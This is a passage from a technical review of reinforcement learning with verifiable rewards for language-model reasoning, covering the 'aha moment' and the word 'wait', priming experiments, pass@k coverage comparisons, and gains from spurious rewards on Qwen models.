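The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A higher $d'$ means the word separates faulty steps from correct ones better, while a lower $c$ means the model writes the word more readily whether the step is faulty or correct.

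For the Olmo 3 base model, "wait" followed 47.1% of the faulty openings and 19.9% of the correct ones, giving a $d'$ of 0.77 and a $c$ of 0.46. After zero-RL, the rates rose to 73.7% and 25.4%, so $d'$ rose to 1.29 and $c$ fell to 0.01. "Wait" had become a better sign of an error, but the model also wrote it after a quarter of the correct openings. A keyword count would have shown only that the word became more common. The test covers only arithmetic mistakes, and it measures whether the model reacts to a mistake, not whether it corrects it.

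### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek-R1-Zero brought these behaviours to wide attention. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, using GRPO with no supervised fine-tuning. They prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer in separate tags, without advising it how to reason. They gave equal weight to two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for following the format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question.

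The model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised the final score to 86.7%. The gain in pass@1 is about 19 of the 30 problems, far too many to be noise. On MATH, the three easiest levels quickly reached 90 to 95%, while the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run.

Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. By the end of training, the ten reflective words appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

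The paper illustrates the change with an equation containing nested square roots. An intermediate version of the model squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree polynomial, and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then restarted from the original equation. The printed excerpt stops shortly afterwards, so it shows backtracking but not whether the second attempt went better.

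Guo and colleagues take the growing counts as evidence that reinforcement learning (RL) developed these strategies, but the counts are totals, and responses were also getting longer. If responses became ten times as long and contained seven times as many reflective words, the model would be using those words less often per token.

The timing of the "wait" spikes is also hard to interpret. They came at about step 8,200, when the researchers raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and the length of responses jumped. The longer limit may have given the model room to reconsider, or the model may have produced more text of every kind.

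Later work gives reasons not to treat longer responses as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues found a length bias in the GRPO objective. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran zero-RL on a 104-billion-parameter model with limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The higher limit nearly doubled the average response length but barely raised the reward. Responses also kept getting longer on easy questions that the model already answered correctly on the first try.

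### Reflection before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-V3-Base already showed reflection before RL. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 MATH questions with the prompt from the R1-Zero run, and counted reflections by combining keywords with a judge model. They found a fair number, including one response that broke off to write "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they examined, from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families, also reflected at times. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base, so RL increased the behaviour rather than creating it.

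The supplement to DeepSeek's own paper offers an explanation. It acknowledges that the pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many reasoning traces. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues did not add those answers deliberately, but the base model had seen worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

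*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, tested models during pretraining by planting mistakes in chains of thought and checking whether the model could still reach the correct answer. This tests whether a model can recover from a mistake, not just whether it writes words that signal a correction. The paper found that this ability appears early in pretraining and improves as pretraining continues.

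Other base models respond differently to RL. In SimpleRL-Zoo (2025), Zeng and colleagues applied zero-RL to ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Longer responses did not always come with more verification, although verification did increase in some small models outside the Qwen family. Much of the early open work used Qwen2.5 models, whose behavior may not be typical.

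### Where the word "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues looked for where models learn to write "wait" by following them through their training stages. They collected 18 zero-RL runs whose base models almost never wrote the word. The nine base models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points across the 18 runs, but in 17 of them the trained model still wrote "wait" less than once per 20,000 tokens.

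Some of these gains start from artificially low scores. Qwen2.5-32B scored only 10.8% with the prompt template used to train Open-Reasoner-Zero, so part of its improvement probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. Even so, large improvements do not require the word. The table shows some of the runs, with rates per 1,000 tokens.

| Model | Training | MATH-500, before → after | "Wait", before → after |
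|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (SimpleRL-Zoo) | Zero-RL | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
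| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero | Zero-RL on a base that writes "wait" | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

Other phrases did not replace "wait". In the researchers' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math models, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" hardly ever opened a sentence at the end of training. "Wait" was also rare outside MATH-500. On five other benchmarks, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with zero-RL never wrote it more than three times.

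Models usually pick up the word from training data. This is easiest to see in Olmo 3, because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. The word appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a stage whose data included reasoning traces. Fine-tuning has a similar effect. Of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces whose base models did not use the word, 13 began using it. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, began opening sentences with "but" and "perhaps", which suggests that a model copies whichever words its training traces use. These comparisons show at which stage of training the word appeared, but not which documents it came from.

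General-Reasoner is the only zero-RL run that broke the pattern. Its base, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After training, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, mostly in self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Other sampling settings gave rates between 0.14 and 0.37, so the finding did not depend on one sample. The same recipe on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base stayed below the threshold, as did the researchers' own GRPO run on a Qwen3-4B base. Kou and colleagues suggest that the habit was already latent in the 4-billion-parameter base, since Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with more reasoning and synthetic data. It is unclear whether that data contained reasoning traces.

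When a model already uses the word, the effect of RL depends on the training recipe. The released Olmo 3 run raised the word's rate from about 5 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens, and a run on MiMo-7B, whose pretraining data included reasoning text, raised it from 4.95 to 6.62. The researchers then trained the same Olmo 3 base for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no KL penalty. The rate fell to 0.81 times the base's, compared with 1.58 times for the released run at the same step.

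Kou and colleagues did not test a model as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run looks more like the Olmo 3 and MiMo runs than the 17 runs in which "wait" never appeared, because its base model was trained on reasoning traces and sometimes wrote the word. A team that reports that "wait" emerged during RL should first count how often the base model writes it with the same prompt and sampling settings.

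### Self-verification at a trillion parameters

Tang and colleagues argue that scale changes what RL can produce. They applied zero-RL to a one-trillion-parameter base model, which scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after the first stage of training. They report that the model began to verify its own work without being rewarded for it. Their 104-billion-parameter model had needed a hand-designed reward to guide it towards structured, self-checking responses.

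*Ring-Zero* gives an example as evidence of self-verification. Asked how much liquid a partly filled horizontal tank contains, the model worked out the volume, compared it with a standard formula, and rechecked its integration. Both checks agreed with its answer, and it kept the answer. This shows that the trained model sometimes verifies its work, but *Ring-Zero* doesn't report how often the trained model or the base model does so, so the example cannot show how much of this behaviour RL added.

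On difficult problems, the model sometimes wrote "brain fart" or praised its own ideas, and Tang and colleagues suspect it learned this from internet forums in its pretraining data. Self-checking could have the same source. A larger base model may contain more such patterns for RL to strengthen, which would explain why the smaller model needed help.

### Giving a model the behaviours before training

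The studies so far mostly observe what happens during training. Gandhi and colleagues changed the starting model and looked at the effect on later learning.

They first trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. Both models got 250 steps of PPO with four rollouts per puzzle, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. Both started with low scores. At around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

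The difference was visible before training. The Qwen base model showed all four behaviours more often than the Llama one, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is over twenty times larger. The larger Llama model showed more of them than the smaller Llama, but still rarely backtracked.

How often a model backtracks before training affects whether reinforcement learning can make backtracking more common. Suppose a model backtracks in 10 of 100 rollouts, and 4 of those 10 succeed, compared with 18 of the other 90. The average reward is 0.22. Rollouts with backtracking average 0.40, an advantage of +0.18, and the rest average 0.20, an advantage of −0.02, so the update makes backtracking more common. If the model never backtracks, there is no such rollout to reward, even if backtracking would have helped.

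Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues tested the explanation by "priming" the models, which means briefly fine-tuning them on examples of the behaviours before RL. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve Countdown puzzles using only specified behaviours, and made training sets of 1,000 responses each. One set contained only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other behaviour, and one contained all four behaviours. After priming with all four, the same RL brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

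The researchers tested whether priming helped only by teaching the model to write more before answering. They primed models with an empty chain of thought, and with one full of placeholder tokens that matched the length of the real examples. The extra tokens alone did not help. Llama ended at around 30 to 35%, about the same as without priming, and Qwen did worse than usual because the empty examples taught it to stop using the behaviours it already had.

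The example solutions did not need to be correct either, since Llama did equally well when every example showed the behaviours but ended in a wrong answer. The examples gave the model a way to search, and the RL that followed still used a verifier to reward only the searches that reached correct answers. Whether such preparation also helps when the reward is weaker than a verifier is a separate question.

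Priming on Countdown puzzles might teach tricks specific to Countdown, so the last experiment used general mathematical text. Gandhi and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-32B classify 200,000 documents from each of two collections of mathematical web pages, OpenWebMath and FineMath, and found that verification and backtracking were rare even there. They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens from OpenWebMath, one from documents that showed the behaviours and one from documents that hardly did, and had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite both as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama improved under RL about as much as Qwen after further pretraining on the first set, but only a little after further pretraining on the second.

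That comparison controls well for the amount and format of the mathematics. It is a weaker test of natural text, because the instructions for rewriting the first set called for the behaviours. Some of the behaviours probably came from the rewriting model rather than the web pages.

In models primed with all four behaviours, RL increased backtracking and verification and reduced backward chaining and subgoal setting. But backward chaining and subgoal setting each persisted when the priming examples paired it only with backtracking. Which behaviours RL suppresses therefore depends on which others the model can use, and probably on the task. Trying combinations and checking them is often enough to solve a small arithmetic puzzle, while a long proof may depend more on subgoals.

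These experiments are good evidence that the habits of the starting model can determine how much RL improves it. They are most informative about backtracking, because every priming set that contained real behaviours included it. They didn't test verification, subgoal setting or backward chaining alone, and they cover only one game and two families of small models.

### Whether the checks themselves raise accuracy

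Priming changes how a model learns, but that doesn't establish whether the checks in a trained model's responses make its answers correct. All the tokens of a rollout share one advantage, so training can make a habitual "let me double-check" more common even if it never changes anything.

The simplest test compares the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. Liu and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on MATH questions and found that responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. This is weak evidence either way, because a model may reflect more on problems it finds hard, so those responses could be less accurate even if reflecting helps.

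Removing the word "wait" gives a more direct test. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait,". The fine-tuned model used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens and scored 41.0% on MATH-500. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word had vanished, accuracy had risen to 77.6%, and responses had shrunk from 2,466 tokens to 767. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had originally hit the length limit and earned no reward, but the word also vanished when they repeated the experiment with a much higher limit.

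In the Countdown experiments, by contrast, RL kept and strengthened the backtracking that priming had introduced, probably because backtracking helped the model solve the problems. A model solving Countdown has to try combinations that fail, whereas the solutions in the "wait" experiment were short and already correct, so "wait" may have been little more than a way to start a sentence.

Studies of finished models also suggest that many visible checks contribute little. Kou and colleagues cite work showing that reflections after a model has reached an answer mostly confirm it, and that blocking words such as "wait" lowers RL-trained models' accuracy only slightly, though a model can still check its work without those words. Tang and colleagues cut repetitive verification and other redundant text from their trillion-parameter model's correct responses and fine-tuned the base model on the shortened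 versions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 89.1% to 92.3%. They had also chosen the shortest correct response to each question, so the result does not show that removing checks caused the gain, but the model evidently did not need all of them.

The word does affect what comes next, however. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after a correct step and let Olmo 3 continue. The base model revised the step in 11.7% of cases after "Wait," and 5.0% after "Next,". After zero-RL, the figures were 20.8% and 5.5%. A judge model identified the revisions, so the exact rates are uncertain. Very few revisions replaced a correct value with a wrong one, but the test included no faulty steps, so it didn't measure whether the extra revisions fix mistakes. Measuring that would require inserting the same words after faulty steps and scoring the final answers with a verifier.

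## Judging whether ability grew or was only made reliable

When pass@1 rises after training, the model may be solving problems that it could not solve before, or it may be reliably solving problems that it used to solve only occasionally. The verifier rewards both, and a single accuracy figure does not separate them. The usual test is to sample many answers to each problem from the base model and the trained model, and compare their pass@k scores over a range of k.

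### Comparing whole pass@k curves

Suppose a test has only two problems. The base model solves problem A in 30% of samples and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to 0.05%. A problem with success probability $p$ has a pass@k of $1-(1-p)^k$, so the averages over the two problems are:

| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
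| 64 | 86% | 52% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 56% |

The trained model has the higher pass@k with six or fewer samples, and the base model has the higher pass@k with seven or more. Training nearly tripled pass@1 but lowered pass@256 by almost 44 points. The trained model can still solve problem B, but its correct answers are now forty times rarer.

If the trained model's pass@k curve stays above the base model's at every k, the trained model solves more problems with the same number of samples. If the curves meet at large k, training only made existing successes more frequent. If they cross, training also reduced coverage, meaning pass@k at large k.

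Comparing the base and trained models requires matching prompts and sampling settings, and problems whose answers are hard to guess. The problems must also be hard enough that the base model doesn't solve nearly all of them when given many samples. On MATH-500, some base models already reach about 96% with 256 samples, so the two models' curves can hardly separate there.

### Curves that cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with their zero-RL versions from SimpleRL-Zoo. They also included two models known for strong AIME results, one trained with Dr. GRPO and one with DAPO. Both models in each comparison received the same prompts, without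 worked examples, and were sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate problems in mathematics and physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model but fell behind as k grew. The base model also solved almost every problem there that the trained model solved. The results for code followed the same pattern, which matters because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

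Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes the model sample good solutions more efficiently but adds no new reasoning. As further evidence, they found that the trained model's responses were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own likelier responses, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. The comparison with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, is more informative. A Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning outscored its base model at every k, so comparing scores across k can detect growth when it occurs.

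They also tried several remedies. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Because training usually lowers token entropy, they also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This recovered only part of the lost performance.

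### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, a base model with hundreds of attempts may reach some correct answers through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore proposed CoT-pass@k, which counts a sample as correct only if its chain of thought is sound as well. If $D$ of $n$ samples meet both conditions, the estimate is

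$$\text{CoT-pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-D}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of 10 samples have the right answer but only 1 has sound reasoning, pass@5 is 0.98 and CoT-pass@5 is 0.50.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain several times, and they applied three rules for accepting a chain, ranging from at least one favourable verdict to all favourable verdicts. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC, and there was no improvement on Minerva Math.

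Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward based only on the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of rollouts contain sound reasoning, and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 30% of the flawed ones. The average reward is 0.42. Sound rollouts then have an average advantage of +0.48 and flawed ones −0.12, before any division by the standard deviation, so the update favours sound reasoning. The argument fails when a flawed shortcut reaches the right answer as often as sound reasoning does. It also doesn't show whether training produces sound reasoning on problems where the base model had none, because it only addresses how often such reasoning occurs.

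Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the chains of thought themselves. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that each model still solved, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, the counts were 5 of 6 clear cases for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. These checks were careful but covered very few problems. Wen and colleagues covered far more responses, but they relied on a fallible judge and a single pair of models. Their judge also required complete reasoning, so it may have rejected some base-model solutions for skipping steps. Guessing inflates the base model's pass@k, but how much is still uncertain.

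### Longer training and better sampling

*ProRL* (2025) instead suggests that earlier runs may have been too short, and too confined to one kind of task, for real exploration to begin. According to Wen and colleagues, its prolonged training produced new reasoning patterns but also some loss of pass@k. They also cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which reported gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024 and a lasting lead on recent LiveCodeBench problems. The pass@k curves of base and trained models therefore often cross, but not always.

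Karan and Du (2025) changed how they sampled from the base model instead of training it. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, say that this resampling, guided by the model's own likelihoods, reached RLVR-level performance.

The idea is to sample from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, for example by raising the probability of each whole response to a power and rescaling. With a power of 4, three responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have new probabilities of about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. Lowering the temperature is only a rough substitute, because it sharpens one token at a time and can favour a likely first step that leads only to unlikely continuations. Sampling whole responses this way takes repeated proposals and comparisons, so every answer needs more computation.

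If such sampling matches RLVR, much of the gain in pass@1 requires no new knowledge, and training mainly saves the computation needed for the search. It also means that, for these models and tasks, more probable responses tend to be better, which self-rewarded training relies on. But the result concerns pass@1, so it does not show whether longer or broader training could add solutions that the base model almost never produces.

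### Which problems training loses

Work from 2026 looks at individual problems, because an average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 passes, with eight rollouts per problem. They point out that one success in eight rollouts suggests a success rate of about 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 1. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256.

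To test this, they restricted updates to problems with a chosen number of successes. Updating only on problems with no success in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model on two harder benchmarks, while updating on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it would get no training signal from problems with no successes. This version skipped the subtraction and gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, much as in Zhu and colleagues' training on wrong rollouts alone.

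The result does not prove that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time, yet its pass@256 on that problem is almost exactly 1. The model can therefore already solve many "zero-success" problems.

Chen and colleagues also tracked 976 held-out problems through ordinary RLVR. The base model solved 711 of them at least once in 256 samples. By the end of training, the model solved 38 new problems but no longer solved 152 of the original 711. Some of these changes are sampling noise, since a problem solved once in 256 samples can easily go unsolved in the next 256. Counting only problems that went from no successes to at least five, or the reverse, leaves 3 gains and 32 losses. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses of that size would be about equally common, so the losses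 are real, but the 3 gains could be chance.

Most of the drop in pass@256 came late in training. On two of the harder benchmarks, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early is therefore a sensible precaution that gives up little pass@1. These figures come from one run per method on one model. Training also repeated the same 7,500 problems twenty times, which may be why longer training hurt here when *ProRL* reported benefits from it.

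Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, sorted problems by the base model's success rate to find where the losses occurred. Three GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-7B raised average pass@1 on Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set, from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%. But pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points on boundary problems, which the base model solved in under 10% of samples but had a fair chance of solving within 256 samples. The size of this loss is uncertain because the paper counts 201 lost problems overall but 654 among boundary problems alone.

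Zhou argues that a rare solution can disappear before training rewards it. Most groups of rollouts for such a problem contain no correct answer and so give no signal, while updates on easier problems change the same weights. To prevent this, Zhou skipped the reward update on any problem that the base model failed eight times out of eight, and instead applied a KL penalty that kept the policy near the base model on those problems. Pass@1 rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%.

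Chen and colleagues updated only on problems with eight failures, while Zhou shielded such problems from reward updates, and both raised pass@256. Both methods limit the damage that training on easier problems does to rare solutions. Zhou says the penalty cannot discover solutions absent from the base model, even though pass@256 rose nearly four points above the base model's. A higher pass@256 can itself be a gain in reliability, since raising a success rate from 0.1% to 1% lifts pass@256 from 23% to 92%.

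### Lost solutions that the model can still finish

A trained model may stop producing a solution because it can no longer carry it out or because it no longer starts it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished these possibilities using Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and a rule-based verifier. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. Solutions can therefore lose variety even when the reward is accurate and the model is not rewarding itself.

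They then supplied only the first number and operation, for example "4 ×" for the puzzle of making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. At step 275, the model completed a solution with the chosen opening in 21.2% of attempts, compared with 1.8% without the hint. For 28 openings that had appeared at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275, the later model succeeded 52.9% of the time when given the opening, compared with 47.5% for the earlier model. The later model could still do the arithmetic but had stopped choosing those first steps. On longer mathematics problems, Zhou and Li found that difficulty carrying out the later steps also limits performance.

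In the same run, whether training raised or lowered coverage depends on the starting point of the comparison. Pass@256 rose from 22.8% for the base model to 59.6% at step 50, then fell to 38.5% at step 275. Fewer than 3% of the base model's responses had a valid format, so much of the early rise probably came from learning to format answers.

Loss of variety also depends on the training that came before RLVR. On average across six mathematics benchmarks, SimpleRL-Zoo's training of Qwen2.5-7B raised pass@1 from 37.9% to 51.0% but left pass@64 at about 76%. Olmo 3's RLVR stage, which followed supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, raised pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%. The model families and training data also differ, so the earlier stages may not fully explain why pass@64 rose only in Olmo 3.

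### Adding solutions from a teacher

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to expand coverage directly. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems at or just beyond the model's limit, fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times on each of five models.

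Average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a problem 256 times. But the teacher's solutions brought in outside reasoning, and the comparison did not include a model given those solutions without reinforcement learning. The gain therefore fits Yue and colleagues' view that new reasoning patterns come from a teacher.

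Some starting scores were also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge competition mathematics, scored 15.2% on MATH-500. Cut-off responses could explain such a low score, and part of the improvement may then come from learning to finish before the cutoff.

### Changes inside the model

Bangera and Gupta looked for changes in both the internal activity and the answers of OLMo-2-1B across 13 checkpoints of RLVR, testing it on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of only three of the 128 problems they tested.

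Researchers planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions and trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to detect them. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random faulty example above a random correct one, where 0.5 is guessing. For the main type of error, AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout the model's training, with no clear trend. A probe trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones reached 0.93 at the final answer but was close to chance at the intermediate steps.

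This suggests that training changed the model's output more than its internal representation of arithmetic errors. It does not show that reasoning as a whole stayed the same, since a model could choose better strategies while representing errors the same way. The first checkpoint came 200 steps into RLVR, on a model that had already been through other post-training, so the study missed any change before then. The model also gained only 3.3 points, so there was little improvement to explain.

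### What evidence would settle the question

A language model gives almost every possible response some probability, so with unlimited samples it would eventually solve nearly everything. It is therefore useful to ask whether a solution was "already in the base model" only for a stated number of samples. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Ten thousand failures would lower that limit to 0.03%.

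To show convincingly that a model gained new ability, a study would need problems that the base model fails in many thousands of attempts, even with examples in the prompt to help with the format, and that the trained model solves repeatedly by sound reasoning. The problems would have to be too new to be in the pretraining data, and the result would have to hold across several training runs without a teacher's solutions. No study described here meets all these conditions.

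Showing that RLVR only improves reliability would require the base model to match the trained model at a practical k on tasks where guessing almost never works, such as well-tested programs or formal proofs. Yue and colleagues did part of this with code. The result would also have to hold after long training on varied tasks and in much larger models, whereas the largest model compared here has 32 billion parameters. For small models trained briefly on mathematics, the evidence favours improved reliability, often with some loss of coverage, but it does not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

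### Choosing between pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the right measure when a user gets one answer and cannot easily check it, or when extra samples would cost too much or take too long. Tutoring and most chat use are like this. In the two-problem example, such a user is much better off with the trained model, because a 2% chance of solving problem B was little use to them.

Pass@k matters when something can pick out the correct attempt. A programmer with good tests can run 100 candidate programs and keep one that passes, and a proof checker allows the same kind of search. Pass@k also matters for a model that will generate training data or go through more reinforcement learning, because training can reward only the solutions that appear among its rollouts. The relevant k is the number of samples the user can draw, so a drop in pass@256 doesn't matter to someone who will draw only eight samples.

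A user who relies on majority voting should measure maj@k instead, since a rare correct answer raises pass@256 but seldom wins a vote.

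## Ruling out false gains: random rewards, leaked test problems and weak baselines

A higher score after training does not by itself show that the model has become more capable or that the reward was good. The model may have recalled test problems from its pretraining data, or training may have strengthened a habit that happens to suit the test. Researchers may also have tested the untrained model with a prompt that lowered its score. This problem matters most for intrinsic rewards, because much of the evidence for them comes from a few Qwen models that improve under almost any reward.

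### Gains from rewards that ignore the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 |
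| Incorrect | A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any non-empty `\boxed{}` | 13.8 |

For the incorrect reward, Shao and colleagues trained only on problems where the majority answer was wrong. They suggest these wrong answers were often close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. The model also had to state a readable answer to earn the reward.

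It is harder to explain why the random reward works. Most of the rewarded responses are correct, but that doesn't explain it, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, a coin flip rewards about six of the correct ones and penalizes the rest of them.

The gains differed more between rewards on other tests. On AIME 2024, the random reward added 10.2 points and the gold reward added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the model's release, the gold reward clearly raised the score most, and the other rewards changed it by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

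Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under all four non-random rewards. The OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with the gold reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained from informative rewards, but random and incorrect rewards left the Llama models about the same or made them worse. A researcher who tested only Qwen models could easily have concluded that the correctness of the reward hardly matters.

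### Reasoning written as code

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code and predicts its output without being able to run it, which may explain part of the difference. Before reinforcement learning, the model did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without code. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of responses contained code. With gold rewards, the share also rose at first but fell later as the model got better at reasoning in words.

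Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems where the model switched from words to code. Harder problems may also discourage the model from using code, so this breakdown alone does not show that code improves accuracy. Shao and colleagues therefore made the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because these models do not reason well in code.

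They also tried to suppress the habit by giving no reward to responses that contained the word "python". The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, so writing code is evidently not the only useful habit that training can strengthen. A reward for avoiding repeated text also raised the model's scores.

### How clipping could favour frequent behaviour

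The first version of *Spurious Rewards* suggested that a bias in GRPO's clipping might explain the gains from random rewards, and Shao and colleagues made this their main explanation in the 2026 revision. The argument depends on making several updates from one batch. They split each batch of 1,024 rollouts into eight updates, so clipping could take effect in the later ones.

Under a random reward, a token is equally likely to be in a rewarded or a penalized rollout, so without clipping the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. With the usual 20% limit, clipping removes only the upward push when the probability ratio $\rho$ from the GRPO objective is above 1.2, and only the downward push when it is below 0.8. The average push is therefore

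$$\text{average push} \propto \begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive constant and a positive push raises the token's probability.

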